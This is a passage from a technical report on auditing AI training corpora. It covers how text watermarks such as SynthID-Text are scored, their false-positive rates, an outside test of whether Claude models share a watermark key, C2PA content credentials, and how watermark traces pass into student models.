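3. It pairs the candidates at random. A candidate with bit 1 beats one with bit 0, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winners meet in the next round, with new bits, until one token remains.

In symbols, the bit for token *x* in round ℓ is

*g*ₗ(*x*, *c*) = hash(*k*ₗ, *c*, *x*) mod 2

where *c* stands for the preceding tokens and *k*ₗ is the key for that round. A tournament of *m* rounds needs 2*ᵐ* candidates, which is more than a billion for 30 rounds, so in practice the software calculates the odds of each outcome. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round:

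*p*′(*w*) = *p*(*w*) × (1 + *g*(*w*) − *r*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* before the round, *p*′(*w*) is its probability afterwards, and *r* is the total probability of the tokens with bit 1. If "overcast" and "grey" each start at 50%, their two bits have four equally likely combinations.

| Bit for "overcast" | Bit for "grey" | Chance of "overcast" after the round | Average bit of the chosen word |
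|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Averaged over the four rows, "overcast" comes up half the time, so the watermark favours neither word in the long run. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates a theorem from the *Nature* paper that extends this to any number of rounds and any set of probabilities. But the chosen word's bit averages 0.625, and the watermark is the excess over the 0.5 that a word chosen without the key would average.

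The excess is smaller when the next word is more predictable. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. If the model gives that word a 99% probability, the average bit after one round is 0.505, which is almost no signal. Extra rounds strengthen the mark, but each adds less than the one before because earlier rounds have already made the outcome more certain. In the weather example, the average bit is 0.625 for round one and 0.609 for round two.

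To test whether users noticed watermarks, Google researchers compared feedback on 20 million Gemini responses, some of them watermarked, and found no appreciable difference, according to Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier*. In a smaller controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

### Scoring a text against the key

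A detector recomputes the bits for every token in a text and averages them. If the writer didn't use the key, each bit is in effect a fair coin, so the average should be close to 0.5. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the test statistic for *n* tokens and *m* rounds, where *ḡ* is the average bit:

*z* = (*ḡ* − ½) / √(1/(4*mn*))

The *z*-score measures how many standard deviations the average lies above the value expected by chance. A plain average gives every round equal weight, but early rounds carry more of the signal. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that SynthID-Text therefore offers a weighted average that counts early rounds more heavily. SynthID-Text also offers a Bayesian score, which compares how likely the observed bits would be with and without the watermark.

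Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) analysed these scores mathematically in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*. They found that the plain average gets weaker as the designer adds rounds, because the faint later rounds dilute the strong early ones, and that the Bayesian score is less affected. They also found that detection works best when each bit has an even chance of being 0 or 1, as in the scheme described above.

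For checking a training corpus, a *z*-score may still be a better choice than the more powerful Bayesian score, because its false-positive rate can be calculated directly from probability theory. With a Bayesian score, the auditor has to estimate that rate from sample texts, and no sample of ordinary size can establish a rate of one in a billion. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids the Bayesian score in its own comparisons for a similar reason, since a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

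### False flags in a billion passages

If a simple watermark gives one score per token, an unmarked passage of 400 tokens (about 300 words) should have a mean score of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√400 = 0.025. A passage with a mean of 0.6 is therefore four standard deviations above chance (*z* = 4). An unmarked passage scores that high about 0.003% of the time.

A score of 4 would be convincing evidence about one student's essay, but a detector that flags every passage scoring 4 or more will flag about 32,000 of every billion unmarked passages. If each of twenty model generations has its own key and the auditor tests them all, each passage has twenty chances to score that high by luck, and the number of false flags rises to about 630,000 per billion.

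Raising the threshold helps a great deal, but it requires longer passages:

| Threshold for *z* | False flags per billion, one key | False flags per billion, twenty keys | Scores needed for a mean of 0.6 to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,000 | 630,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 290 | 5,700 | 625 |
| 6 | 1 | 20 | 900 |

Even these lengths are underestimates, because scores vary by chance in marked text too. If the mark produces a mean of 0.6 on average, only about half of marked 400-token passages will reach a threshold of 4, compared with about 98% of 900-token passages. Real corpora also contain more than a billion passages. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would make nearly 15 billion passages of 400 tokens, so all the false-flag figures in the table would be about 15 times higher.

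The error rates quoted for watermarks are better suited to checking individual documents than whole corpora. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in a Hindustan Times article that some texts as short as a tweet could have a false-positive chance of one in 10,000. Across a billion unwatermarked passages, that rate would produce 100,000 false positives. OpenAI evaluated its own watermark at a target false-positive rate of 1%, which would produce ten million.

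False flags matter little to a developer who only wants to clean a corpus, because it can delete everything the detector flags. Losing 630,000 innocent passages out of a billion removes only 0.06% of its data. False flags are a much bigger problem for an auditor who wants to show that the ordering claim is false. Suppose a billion passages include 1,000 from a forbidden model, all long enough for the detector to catch 98% of them. At a threshold of 4, it would flag 980 forbidden passages and 32,000 innocent ones, so any particular flag would have only a 3% chance of being right. The auditor could still conclude that the corpus contained forbidden text, because an excess of 980 flags over the expected 32,000 is far more than chance would produce, but could not say which passages were forbidden.

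This assumes that the false flags are independent, but web pages repeat one another. If a human-written cookie notice scores above 4, the detector will flag it on every site that uses it. This repetition doesn't change the average number of false flags, but it groups them together, and a large group could look like a real excess. Removing duplicates first avoids this. The detector also has to count a phrase only once when it recurs within a passage, because a word always gets the same bits when it follows the same words.

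An auditor can reduce the number of false flags by testing fewer keys. To look for breaches in the corpus of Cedar, the invented model from earlier sections, the auditor needs only the keys of models that were unfinished when Cedar's training began, which may be three or four keys instead of twenty. The older keys would help only to show that a text came from a permitted model.

### What European law requires

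Most of the recent marking is a response to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that the outputs of generative systems must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and developers had until 2 December to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. The maximum fines are the same as for the training-data summaries.

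In the summer of 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Companies that sign and follow it are presumed to meet their obligations. The Next Web counts about 190 signatories, of which 82 signed the section for companies that build AI systems. These include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The law's purpose is to help people recognise AI-written content, which doesn't require identifying the model version. Using the same mark for every model a company has ever released seems to satisfy the wording. The duty also has exceptions that matter for a training corpus. It doesn't cover systems that only assist with minor editing, and ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, notes an exception for very short text.

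### Who marks text, and who can check

Google was the earliest to deploy watermarks, starting in 2023, and ACS reports that it now marks most of its AI-generated text. Google has also released SynthID-Text as open-source software, so other developers can add it to their own models with their own keys.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry the watermark, from Claude Opus 3, released in 2024, to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Models launched since August 2026 carried the mark from the start, and Anthropic added it to the older ones over the following months. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit marking to one region.

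Anthropic's watermark is therefore evidence of when a text was written but poor evidence of which model wrote it. A story that Opus 3 wrote in 2024 has no watermark, but one it writes in December 2026 does, as does a story that Fable 5.2 writes the same day. An auditor who took the watermark as a sign of a recent model would wrongly reject Opus 3's 2026 story, which the ordering claim permits as training data for any model trained in 2026.

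OpenAI took a narrower approach. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October and planned to add it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Customers anywhere who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can turn the watermark on for certain models, but it is off by default. Most ChatGPT text from outside the EU therefore remains unmarked.

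Outsiders can't freely check text for either company's watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. OpenAI considers applications for access from researchers and expert organisations case by case. It kept its detector off the public web because the tool could miss watermarks or give false positives.

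An independent auditor might well qualify for access to both detectors, but to check a whole corpus, the auditor would have to submit trillions of tokens of one developer's confidential data to detectors that its rivals run. The rivals could instead hand over their keys, but anyone who holds a key can use it to forge the watermark. A trusted execution environment could in principle hold both the corpus and the keys without revealing either side's secrets to the other, but no developer has announced such an arrangement.

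Even with full access to the detectors, the results would be too general to identify a model generation. Anthropic says its detector can only estimate the likelihood that a text "was partly written by Claude." OpenAI's tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Neither company says its detector returns a model name.

### Do different Claude models use different keys?

If every Claude model had its own key, Anthropic could tell the models apart, even though its detector doesn't let others do so. Neither of its two public explanations directly addresses whether each model has its own key. *How Claude's text watermark works* refers to "our key" in the singular and says that another company's AI would have a different one. The list of marked models doesn't mention keys.

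An outside experiment suggests that several models share a key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. The test relied on how SynthID-Text chooses which tokens to favour, which depends only on the key and the last few tokens. If a model always writes the same tokens just before a choice, the watermark should always push it towards the same option.

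In the final version of the test, the prompt showed a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits. The model had to write the number without spaces, after a short phrase such as "I ate", and then choose plums, limes, dates or kiwis. The test used ten phrases and nine numbers that differed only in their last digit. A watermark should make the choice of fruit depend on the last digit in the same way for every phrase.

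In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran the test on Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was marked, and on Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, which weren't marked yet. He measured how much the share of each model's most common fruit varied with the last digit, after adjusting for differences between phrases. The gap between the highest and lowest shares was 57 percentage points for Fable 5.1, 12 for Sonnet 5 and 7 for Haiku 4.5.

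By November, Anthropic listed the other two models as marked as well, so he repeated the test and added two newer models.

| Model | Gap in September | Gap in November | Correlation with Fable 5.1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12 points | 47 points | 0.86 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | – | 48 points | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | – | 39 points | 0.89 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 points | 13 points | 0.52 |

Sonnet 5's choices changed between September and November, although the prompts and the model's listed name stayed the same. More importantly for the ordering claim, the digits that pushed Fable 5.1 towards a fruit tended to push Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 towards it too. Separate keys would give the models unrelated preferences, while a shared key would give them the same ones if they split the number into the same tokens. Anthropic's token-counting tool indicated that they do.

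This is the best public evidence on the question, but it's indirect. Fable 5.1 refused 44% of the requests in September, and refused more often for some digits than for others. Desyatirikov had decided in advance to treat a result with uneven refusals as inconclusive, and he reported it that way. Qwen3-8B, an unmarked model from another developer, showed a 59-point gap on a similar test because of its own tendencies, so a large gap alone doesn't prove that a watermark exists. The change in Sonnet 5 is harder to explain without a watermark, since the model refused no requests and its new pattern matched Fable's. Anthropic lists Haiku 4.5 as marked, but the test found no convincing pattern in it. Desyatirikov did not have access to Anthropic's detector, which could have confirmed whether the responses carried the mark.

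His earlier attempts also show how easily an outsider can miss a watermark. He ran ten versions of a published test on Fable 5.1 and found nothing. He later found one possible reason in experiments on a small open model. SynthID-Text doesn't mark the choice after a sequence of tokens that has already occurred, because doing so would repeat the same bias. If the software also counts sequences in the user's prompt, a test in which the model copies a phrase from the prompt and then chooses a word will measure only unmarked choices, no matter how many answers he collects.

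If a developer did claim to use a different key for each generation, outsiders would likely run a similar test on its models. If the fruit preferences of two models matched closely, the claim would be in doubt.

### What it would take to mark the generation

A developer could make its watermark show which generation wrote a text by giving each generation a separate key, or by using one key for all of them and encoding a version number in the pattern.

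Giving each generation its own key requires little new technology, but the detector has to try every key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) considers a key for every user and rejects the idea as too slow, because ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million users. Trying twenty keys for twenty generations would be far more manageable. Once there is reason to think that a text carries one of the marks, the detector can pick the key with the highest score. With 400 scores and a mean of 0.6 for the right key, it would pick a wrong key at most about 4% of the time.

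The false flags from testing twenty keys are a more serious problem, but a combined design could avoid many of them. SynthID-Text already uses a separate key for each round of its tournament. A developer could use the same keys for some rounds in all its models and change the others with each generation. The detector would first use the shared rounds to test whether one of the developer's models had been involved, then look for the generation only in passages that passed. Dividing the signal would require longer passages.

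A multi-bit watermark carries a message, such as a version number. A number from 1 to 20 takes five bits, and giving every checkpoint of every developer its own number would take many more. In the simplest design, each token carries one bit of the message, so a passage with 400 scores would have only 80 for each of the five bits. If the mean score is 0.6 for a bit of 1 and 0.4 for a bit of 0, the detector will misread each bit about 3.4% of the time, and at least one of the five in about 16% of passages. Reducing the 16% to 1% would take about 1,000 scores. A 16-bit message would need about 4,000 scores, or some 3,000 words, at the same error rate.

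A single misread bit can make a forbidden text look permitted. In ordinary binary, 3 is 00011 and 19 is 10011, so one error could make a nineteenth-generation text look like it came from the third generation. Codes that detect or correct errors would help, but they require extra bits and therefore longer texts.

Better designs use each token more efficiently. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) spreads the whole message across the text instead of assigning each token one bit. Its appendix includes a version of SynthID-Text that carries 16, 32 or 64 bits. This version worked best with about 100 tournament rounds, more than the ordinary version needs to show only that a mark is present. The tests measured the share of the message the detector recovered at a 1% false-positive rate, which is far too high for scanning a corpus.

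With either approach, the developer must decide what counts as a generation. If a generation means a training run, each new run needs a new key or number from its first checkpoint. The mark would help with the forum answer that a test version of Cedar polished only if the developer had marked that version's text too. Anthropic's published lists cover released models, and a company has less reason to mark text that it doesn't expect to leave the company.

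Like a provenance record, a generation mark would depend on the developer's honesty. The company that holds the keys could run a new model with an old model's key, and every detector would attribute the new model's text to the old one. Publishing a fingerprint of each key before the model's training run would stop the company from inventing keys afterwards, but not from using them on the wrong model. Outsiders could check a model with probes like Desyatirikov's only if they had access to it.

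### Text without a detectable mark

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. The biggest gap in watermark coverage is text that models wrote before their developers began marking it, including nearly four years of ChatGPT output. This gap matters less for models trained from now on. If a logged fingerprint proves that a page existed before August 2026, its date rules out any model that first produced text after that month, whether or not the page is marked. Unmarked text from later months is a harder problem, because its date doesn't rule out the newest models.

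Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will keep producing such text. According to the Hindustan Times article, DeepSeek and other Chinese makers of these models have not added watermarks. SynthID-Text works in the software that picks each token, outside the model's weights, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed a scheme that changes the weights so that the model's outputs carry a mark whatever software runs it. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the mark can't be removed. A mark in the weights would suit the ordering claim well because each new set of weights could carry its own, but developers would first have to adopt the scheme.

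Some kinds of text carry a weaker watermark even when a watermarked model writes them. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of it because a program often breaks if the model picks a different term, though comments leave more room for choice. Facts also limit the choice of words, as with Newton's *Principia*. OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics than for psychology, where its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Developers most want synthetic data in the subjects where the watermark is weak. Olmo 3's midtraining, for instance, concentrated on code, mathematics and question answering.

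A 95% detection rate on ordinary prose is enough to reveal a large leak. If a corpus contains 1,000 passages from a forbidden model, each 400 tokens long, the detector will find about 950. But the roughly 50 it misses still make the ordering claim false, and after the developer deletes the passages it found, the same detector will report that the corpus is clean.

Sampling settings can weaken the mark further. Anthropic warns that six of its older models, including Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably produce it when customers change certain settings that control randomness. (Desyatirikov used the default settings, so this doesn't explain his result for Haiku 4.5.) Developers commonly adjust such settings to make synthetic data more varied. An ordering rule would also permit older models as teachers most readily, so a developer that obeyed the rule could end up with a corpus whose marks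 are especially hard to read.

Editing weakens a watermark because the detector needs both a marked word and the words before it to be intact. In OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Rephrasing web pages before training, as DatologyAI did for Arcee, will therefore remove most of their marks. If the auditor uses watermarks, the detector has to run on the original pages.

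Rephrasing can also leave a watermark that points to the wrong model. In the chemistry lesson from Cedar's corpus, Ash reworked an answer that Maple had written. If both companies used watermarks, a detector would probably find Ash's, since Ash chose most of the words. The few sentences left from Maple's answer might be too short for the detector to find Maple's watermark, although whether the lesson is allowed depends on them. Similarly, Ash drafted the forum answer and a test version of Cedar polished it. Ash's strong watermark would correctly show that an earlier model wrote most of the text, but the detector would miss Cedar's few changes.

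*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* addresses part of this problem with methods for estimating what share of a text is watermarked. If 90% of the forum answer carried Ash's mark, the other 10% could be a person's corrections, quotations, places where Ash had no real choice of words, or text written by Cedar.

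## Do content credentials survive on the way into a training corpus?

A content credential is a block of signed metadata in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body backed by news organisations, AI developers and social media platforms. It can record details that today's watermarks leave out, including the name and version of the model that made a file. But metadata is easy to separate from content, so a credential is unlikely to reach a text corpus, and one that does may not name the model.

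### What a credential contains

The technical name for a credential is a manifest. C2PA (2026) explains in version 2.3 of its specification how software makes one, and the current version, 2.4, keeps the same basic design:

1. The software writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when and how someone made it.
2. It hashes the file, skipping the space reserved for the credential, and stores the fingerprint as another assertion. This ties the credential to that exact file.
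3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the holder of the key, usually a company or one of its products.
4. If possible, it gets an outside service to timestamp the signature.

The timestamp is optional but recommended, and it matters for old data because a credential without one stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires, which may happen years before an audit. A timestamp can also rule out a model as the author of a page that a crawler found late. If the timestamp on a newspaper article is older than the first text by Birch, the competitor's model in the Cedar example, Birch can't have written the article.

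Some assertions record actions. The first action must be "created" or "opened", and later ones cover edits. An action can also have a source type, which is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for media that a model made from scratch. Other source types cover human edits and mixtures of human and AI work.

Another kind of assertion lists the file's ingredients, such as the photograph someone edited or the prompt someone gave a model. Software checks an ingredient's own credential when adding it, then copies that credential into the new file's credential. It doesn't usually copy the ingredient itself, so, as C2PA acknowledges in an explainer, nobody can later recheck that the ingredient matches its credential.

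### Which fields can name a model?

A content credential could hold all five fields that an auditor needs in a provenance record. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes where each field would go, but few of the fields are compulsory.

| What an auditor needs | Where a credential can hold it | Does C2PA require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | Software agent's version, or model identifier in the AI disclosure | No |
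| Date of generation | Time of the "created" action | Yes |
| Prompt and source text | Ingredients marked as inputs | No |
| Later edits | Actions | Yes, but only supporting software records them |
| Generating model's own record | Ingredient that refers to the training dataset | No |

The credential of an AI-generated file must name a "software agent", the tool or system that made the file. The agent could be an app that sends requests to several models. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, says this entry has the same structure as the entry for the program that writes the claim. That structure requires a name, but the version is optional.

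Version 2.4 of the standard added an AI disclosure with optional fields for a model's name and unique identifier. Only the model's type is mandatory. In code that follows this part of the standard, Google (2026) gives ONNX and Flax as examples of types. ONNX is a file format and Flax is a programming library, and many unrelated models use them.

Issuers tend to give a product name at most. Credentials on ChatGPT images in 2025 typically named GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated several times without changing the name. Credentials on Google's images typically stated only that Google's generative AI had made them.

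Even when a content credential names a specific model, the signer may not vouch for that name. An image editor that receives the name from another service can list it as "gathered" information, which the signer doesn't vouch for. Later software can also redact most assertions when it reuses a file, though it must record that it removed something.

### An image's journey

Suppose that on 10 June 2026 a teacher uses Birch to draw a diagram of a water molecule and write an article about it. Both have credentials that give Birch's exact version. Cedar's developer is collecting images and text for fine-tuning that summer. Under the ordering claim, Cedar's training data can't include anything by Birch, because Birch was still unfinished when Cedar's training began. If the credentials reached the developer, they would show that both files came from Birch.

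The diagram starts as a PNG file with its credential inside. If the teacher crops it in an editor that supports the standard, the editor writes a new credential and keeps the old one as an ingredient. Other editors may delete the credential, or leave it in place with a fingerprint that no longer matches the file. A screenshot produces a new file with no credential.

The teacher then uploads the diagram to a social media site. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that some sites remove metadata during upload, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "most upload paths" strip credentials.

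There are few measurements of how often content credentials survive. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a credential to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial. This result doesn't give a survival rate, because the test covered what platforms displayed for one video, and a platform could keep a credential without displaying it.

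Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes huge snapshots of the web, mostly saves pages without their images, so a developer building an image dataset usually collects the images' addresses from the pages and downloads the files separately. The usual tools then resize each image and save it again, which discards the credential. To keep the credential's information, the developer would have to read it before resizing the image and store it alongside.

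### An article's journey

Plain text has no separate place for metadata. Anthropic, for example, attaches credentials to files such as PNGs and JPEGs but relies on watermarks for text. The standard does offer three ways to give text a credential, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports them all:

- A web page can carry the credential, or a link to it, in its head, a part of the page's code that browsers don't display.
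- Source code and other structured text can carry the credential or its address in a comment.
- Plain text can carry it as a string of invisible characters after the last word.

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of a visible character. Unicode, the standard for digital text, has 256 of them, so each can stand for one value of a byte. Encypher, which sells services based on this technology, reports that they survive copying and pasting.

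What happens next depends on which crawl files the developer uses. Common Crawl's WARC files contain each page's code, while its WET files contain only the text extracted from that code.

| Where the credential is | After copying from a browser | In a full-page file | In a text-only file |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the page's head | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Behind a link in the page's head | Lost | Only the link is sure to remain | Lost |
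| In a comment in the page's code | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| In invisible characters | Probably kept | Kept | Possibly kept |

Full-page files preserve more than text-only files, but developers rarely train on raw page code. Google built its C4 dataset from text-only files. Hugging Face began with full-page files for its FineWeb dataset, then extracted the main text from each page. Either way, a credential in the page's head would be lost before training.

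Invisible characters have the best chance of reaching the corpus. There seem to be no published tests of how often they get through real cleaning software, but some common steps would clearly cause trouble:

- C4 kept only lines that ended in punctuation. The invisible characters come after the final full stop, so this rule would delete the article's last paragraph and the credential with it.
- Unicode classes the zero-width character that marks the start of the credential as a "format" character, but not the variation selectors. A filter for format characters would therefore remove the marker and leave an unlabelled string behind.
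- If a developer splits an article into passages, only the last one keeps the credential. If the developer joins two articles, the result has two credentials, which Encypher's software treats as an error.
- Correcting a typo or deleting a line changes the fingerprint, so the credential no longer matches the text. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another implementation, the standard removes the invisible characters and converts the remaining ones to a common form before hashing, which prevents only mismatches caused by different encodings of the same letter.

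Developers may also want to remove these characters. A 5,000-byte credential adds 5,000 invisible characters to a 500-word article, which has about 3,000 visible ones. People can use the same method to hide instructions for chatbots. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, though they think it is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. The C2PA specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible.

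The teacher's article will therefore probably enter Cedar's corpus as anonymous text. If the developer keeps each document's web address and crawl date, an auditor can still look for a credential in the archived full page.

### Recovering a lost credential

An issuer can keep a copy of each credential in an online repository and make that copy findable from the content itself. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes how the issuer can either hide a short pointer in a watermark or store a fingerprint based on the content's appearance. Unlike a cryptographic hash, this fingerprint changes little when someone resizes the image. If the teacher's diagram lost its credential on social media, an auditor could use either method to find the stored copy.

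The recovered credential would be weaker evidence than the original, because the exact hash no longer matches the altered file. Appearance-based fingerprints sometimes match the wrong image. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes moving a watermark from one image to another as difficult but possible. Someone who moved a watermark from one of Ash's images to one of Birch's could make forbidden data look permitted.

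Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that Google opened its watermark detector for images, video and audio to the public in October 2026, and that it recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. The detector could find AI-made images in a dataset after their content credentials had been lost, but only images from companies that use SynthID.

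Pointers are much less practical for text. A pointer to one of a billion stored credentials needs 30 bits. With the simple multi-bit watermark discussed earlier, reading all 30 bits correctly 99% of the time would take about 8,300 tokens, or more than 6,000 words, a length few web articles reach.

### China's compulsory labels

Since 1 September 2025, China has required companies that offer generative AI services to the public to put a label in the metadata of the files they generate. The label must state that AI generated the content, identify the provider and give the item a reference number. Many kinds of output also need a visible label.

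Platforms have to check uploaded files for the metadata label, tell viewers when they find one, and add a label of their own. The rules also forbid maliciously deleting or forging labels. These requirements address the upload stage, where the teacher's diagram was likely to lose its credential.

China's rules don't require the label to name a model version. The provider could use the label's reference number to look up the version in its own logs, if it recorded the version and kept the logs. The rules don't bind foreign platforms that serve only users outside China, and extracting the text from a file discards the Chinese label, just as it discards a C2PA credential.

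### What a credential proves

A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key signed the credential's statements about a file. With a trusted timestamp, it also proves that the signature existed by a given date. Anyone can create a valid credential with their own key, so C2PA reserves the label "trusted" for signers on its approved list.

A content credential's signature doesn't make the signed statements true. C2PA claims only that software can detect tampering and check the signer, although *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes the signature as assurance that the metadata is accurate. Even an accurate credential can be misread. Anthropic warns that one from Claude may mean only that Claude converted or proofread the file.

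The credential may not protect the whole file either. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard for letting software exclude parts of a file from the fingerprint. A photograph's ordinary metadata can be in an excluded part, so someone could change the date without invalidating the credential. An auditor should therefore rely only on dates that the signer has asserted or a timestamping service has signed.

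Despite these limits, a trusted credential naming Birch would be strong evidence against Cedar's ordering claim. The auditor could conclude almost nothing from a missing credential, because the tool that made the file may not support the C2PA standard, or someone may have removed the credential on purpose. By May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, though other products can also write credentials.

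*From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that treating missing credentials as suspicious would make sense only if people attached them to all content, including human work. At present, an auditor who rejected every document without credentials would reject nearly all of Cedar's corpus, including newspaper articles published before language models existed.

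## Can a trained model reveal whose outputs it learned from?

An auditor may have a finished model but none of its training data, as with Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download but whose training corpora Meta has not released. A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picks up some of the teacher's characteristics, and researchers can now often use these to identify the teacher's model family. To check that the teacher came from an earlier generation, an auditor usually also needs to know its version, which is much harder to recover.

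### Watermarks that pass to the student

A student model trained on watermarked text learns a faint copy of the watermark, an effect researchers call radioactivity. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues measured it in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) using a simple watermark. At each step, the software uses a key and the previous two tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", then makes those tokens more likely.

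A student that reads enough of this text learns that certain words are unusually common after certain pairs of tokens. It learns this only for pairs that appeared in its training data, so a normal watermark detector finds little in the student's ordinary output. A more sensitive test works as follows:

1. Take text that the watermarked teacher wrote, preferably on similar subjects to the student's training data.
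2. Feed it to the student and record the student's most likely next token at each position.
3. Skip repeated combinations of tokens, and any position where the student could have copied the pattern from earlier in the text.
4. Count how many of the remaining predictions are green.

A student that never saw the watermark should score about 25%. Sander and colleagues used 225,000 predictions, enough that a score of 25.4% or higher would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 tries (a p-value of about 10⁻⁵). Step 3, the check for copying, is essential. When they left it out, one version of the test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked text.

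In the main experiment, Llama 2 wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in all, and the older Llama 1 was then fine-tuned on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs.

| What the auditor has | Watermarked share of fine-tuning data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Student's predictions and the watermarked training text | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Student's written answers and the watermarked training text | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
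| Student's predictions only | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Student's predictions only | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

With only the student's written answers, the test needed at least 10% of the training data to be watermarked. Even 1% of this dataset is 140,000 tokens, as much text as a long book, so the test could not detect the one forum answer that a test version of Cedar polished. The auditor also needs the teacher's secret key, or the help of the company that holds it.

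The watermarks that companies use today may leave a weaker trace. When Sander and colleagues based the watermark on one previous token, a test of the student's answers gave an average p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴. With two tokens it was 10⁻¹⁰, and with four it was only 0.04, even though all the training text was watermarked. Longer sequences repeat less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn what follows them. SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic use, usually bases its watermark on four previous tokens. The p-values in the table are probably too optimistic for it, although it is a different scheme and an auditor could compensate by testing more text.

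### How long does the trace last?

Further training weakens the trace. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned one student again on human-written text, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. A developer may be able to remove more of the trace with the targeted methods described in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), though these require knowing the type of watermark and how many previous tokens it uses. A developer could also paraphrase the teacher's text before training on it.

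An honest developer might not notice the watermark. In *TextSeal*, student models that learned mathematics from watermarked reasoning improved by 10 to 15 percentage points on a standard set of problems, about as much as a student trained on unwatermarked reasoning. The test for radioactivity used between 1.4 and 2.2 million distinct predictions for each type of watermark.

A teacher model can leave a mark on a student even if it only scores the student's answers, much as V3 judged answers for DeepSeek. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher's scores favour certain forms of answer and certain ways of solving a problem. The student learns a code from these scores that remains detectable after further training. A developer could in principle use a different code for each generation, so that an auditor could find out which generation had judged a student's work. A list of the models that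 wrote the training data would not show this influence.

A model can also pick up a watermark indirectly. *BitMark* (2025) reports that when a second image generator was trained on watermarked images from a first with the same architecture, a detector found the mark in 99.7% of the second generator's images, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If text behaved the same way, finding Birch's mark in Cedar would not prove that Birch had written any of Cedar's corpus, because Cedar could have picked up the mark from another model trained on Birch's outputs.

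### Recognising a teacher's style

Without a watermark, an auditor can compare the student's writing with that of possible teachers. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small older model, on the outputs of five open models. Shared vocabulary was almost useless for identifying the teacher. Sequences of parts of speech, such as "determiner, adjective, noun, preposition", worked better, identifying the teacher about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The method always names one of the five candidates, so it will be wrong whenever the real teacher isn't among them.

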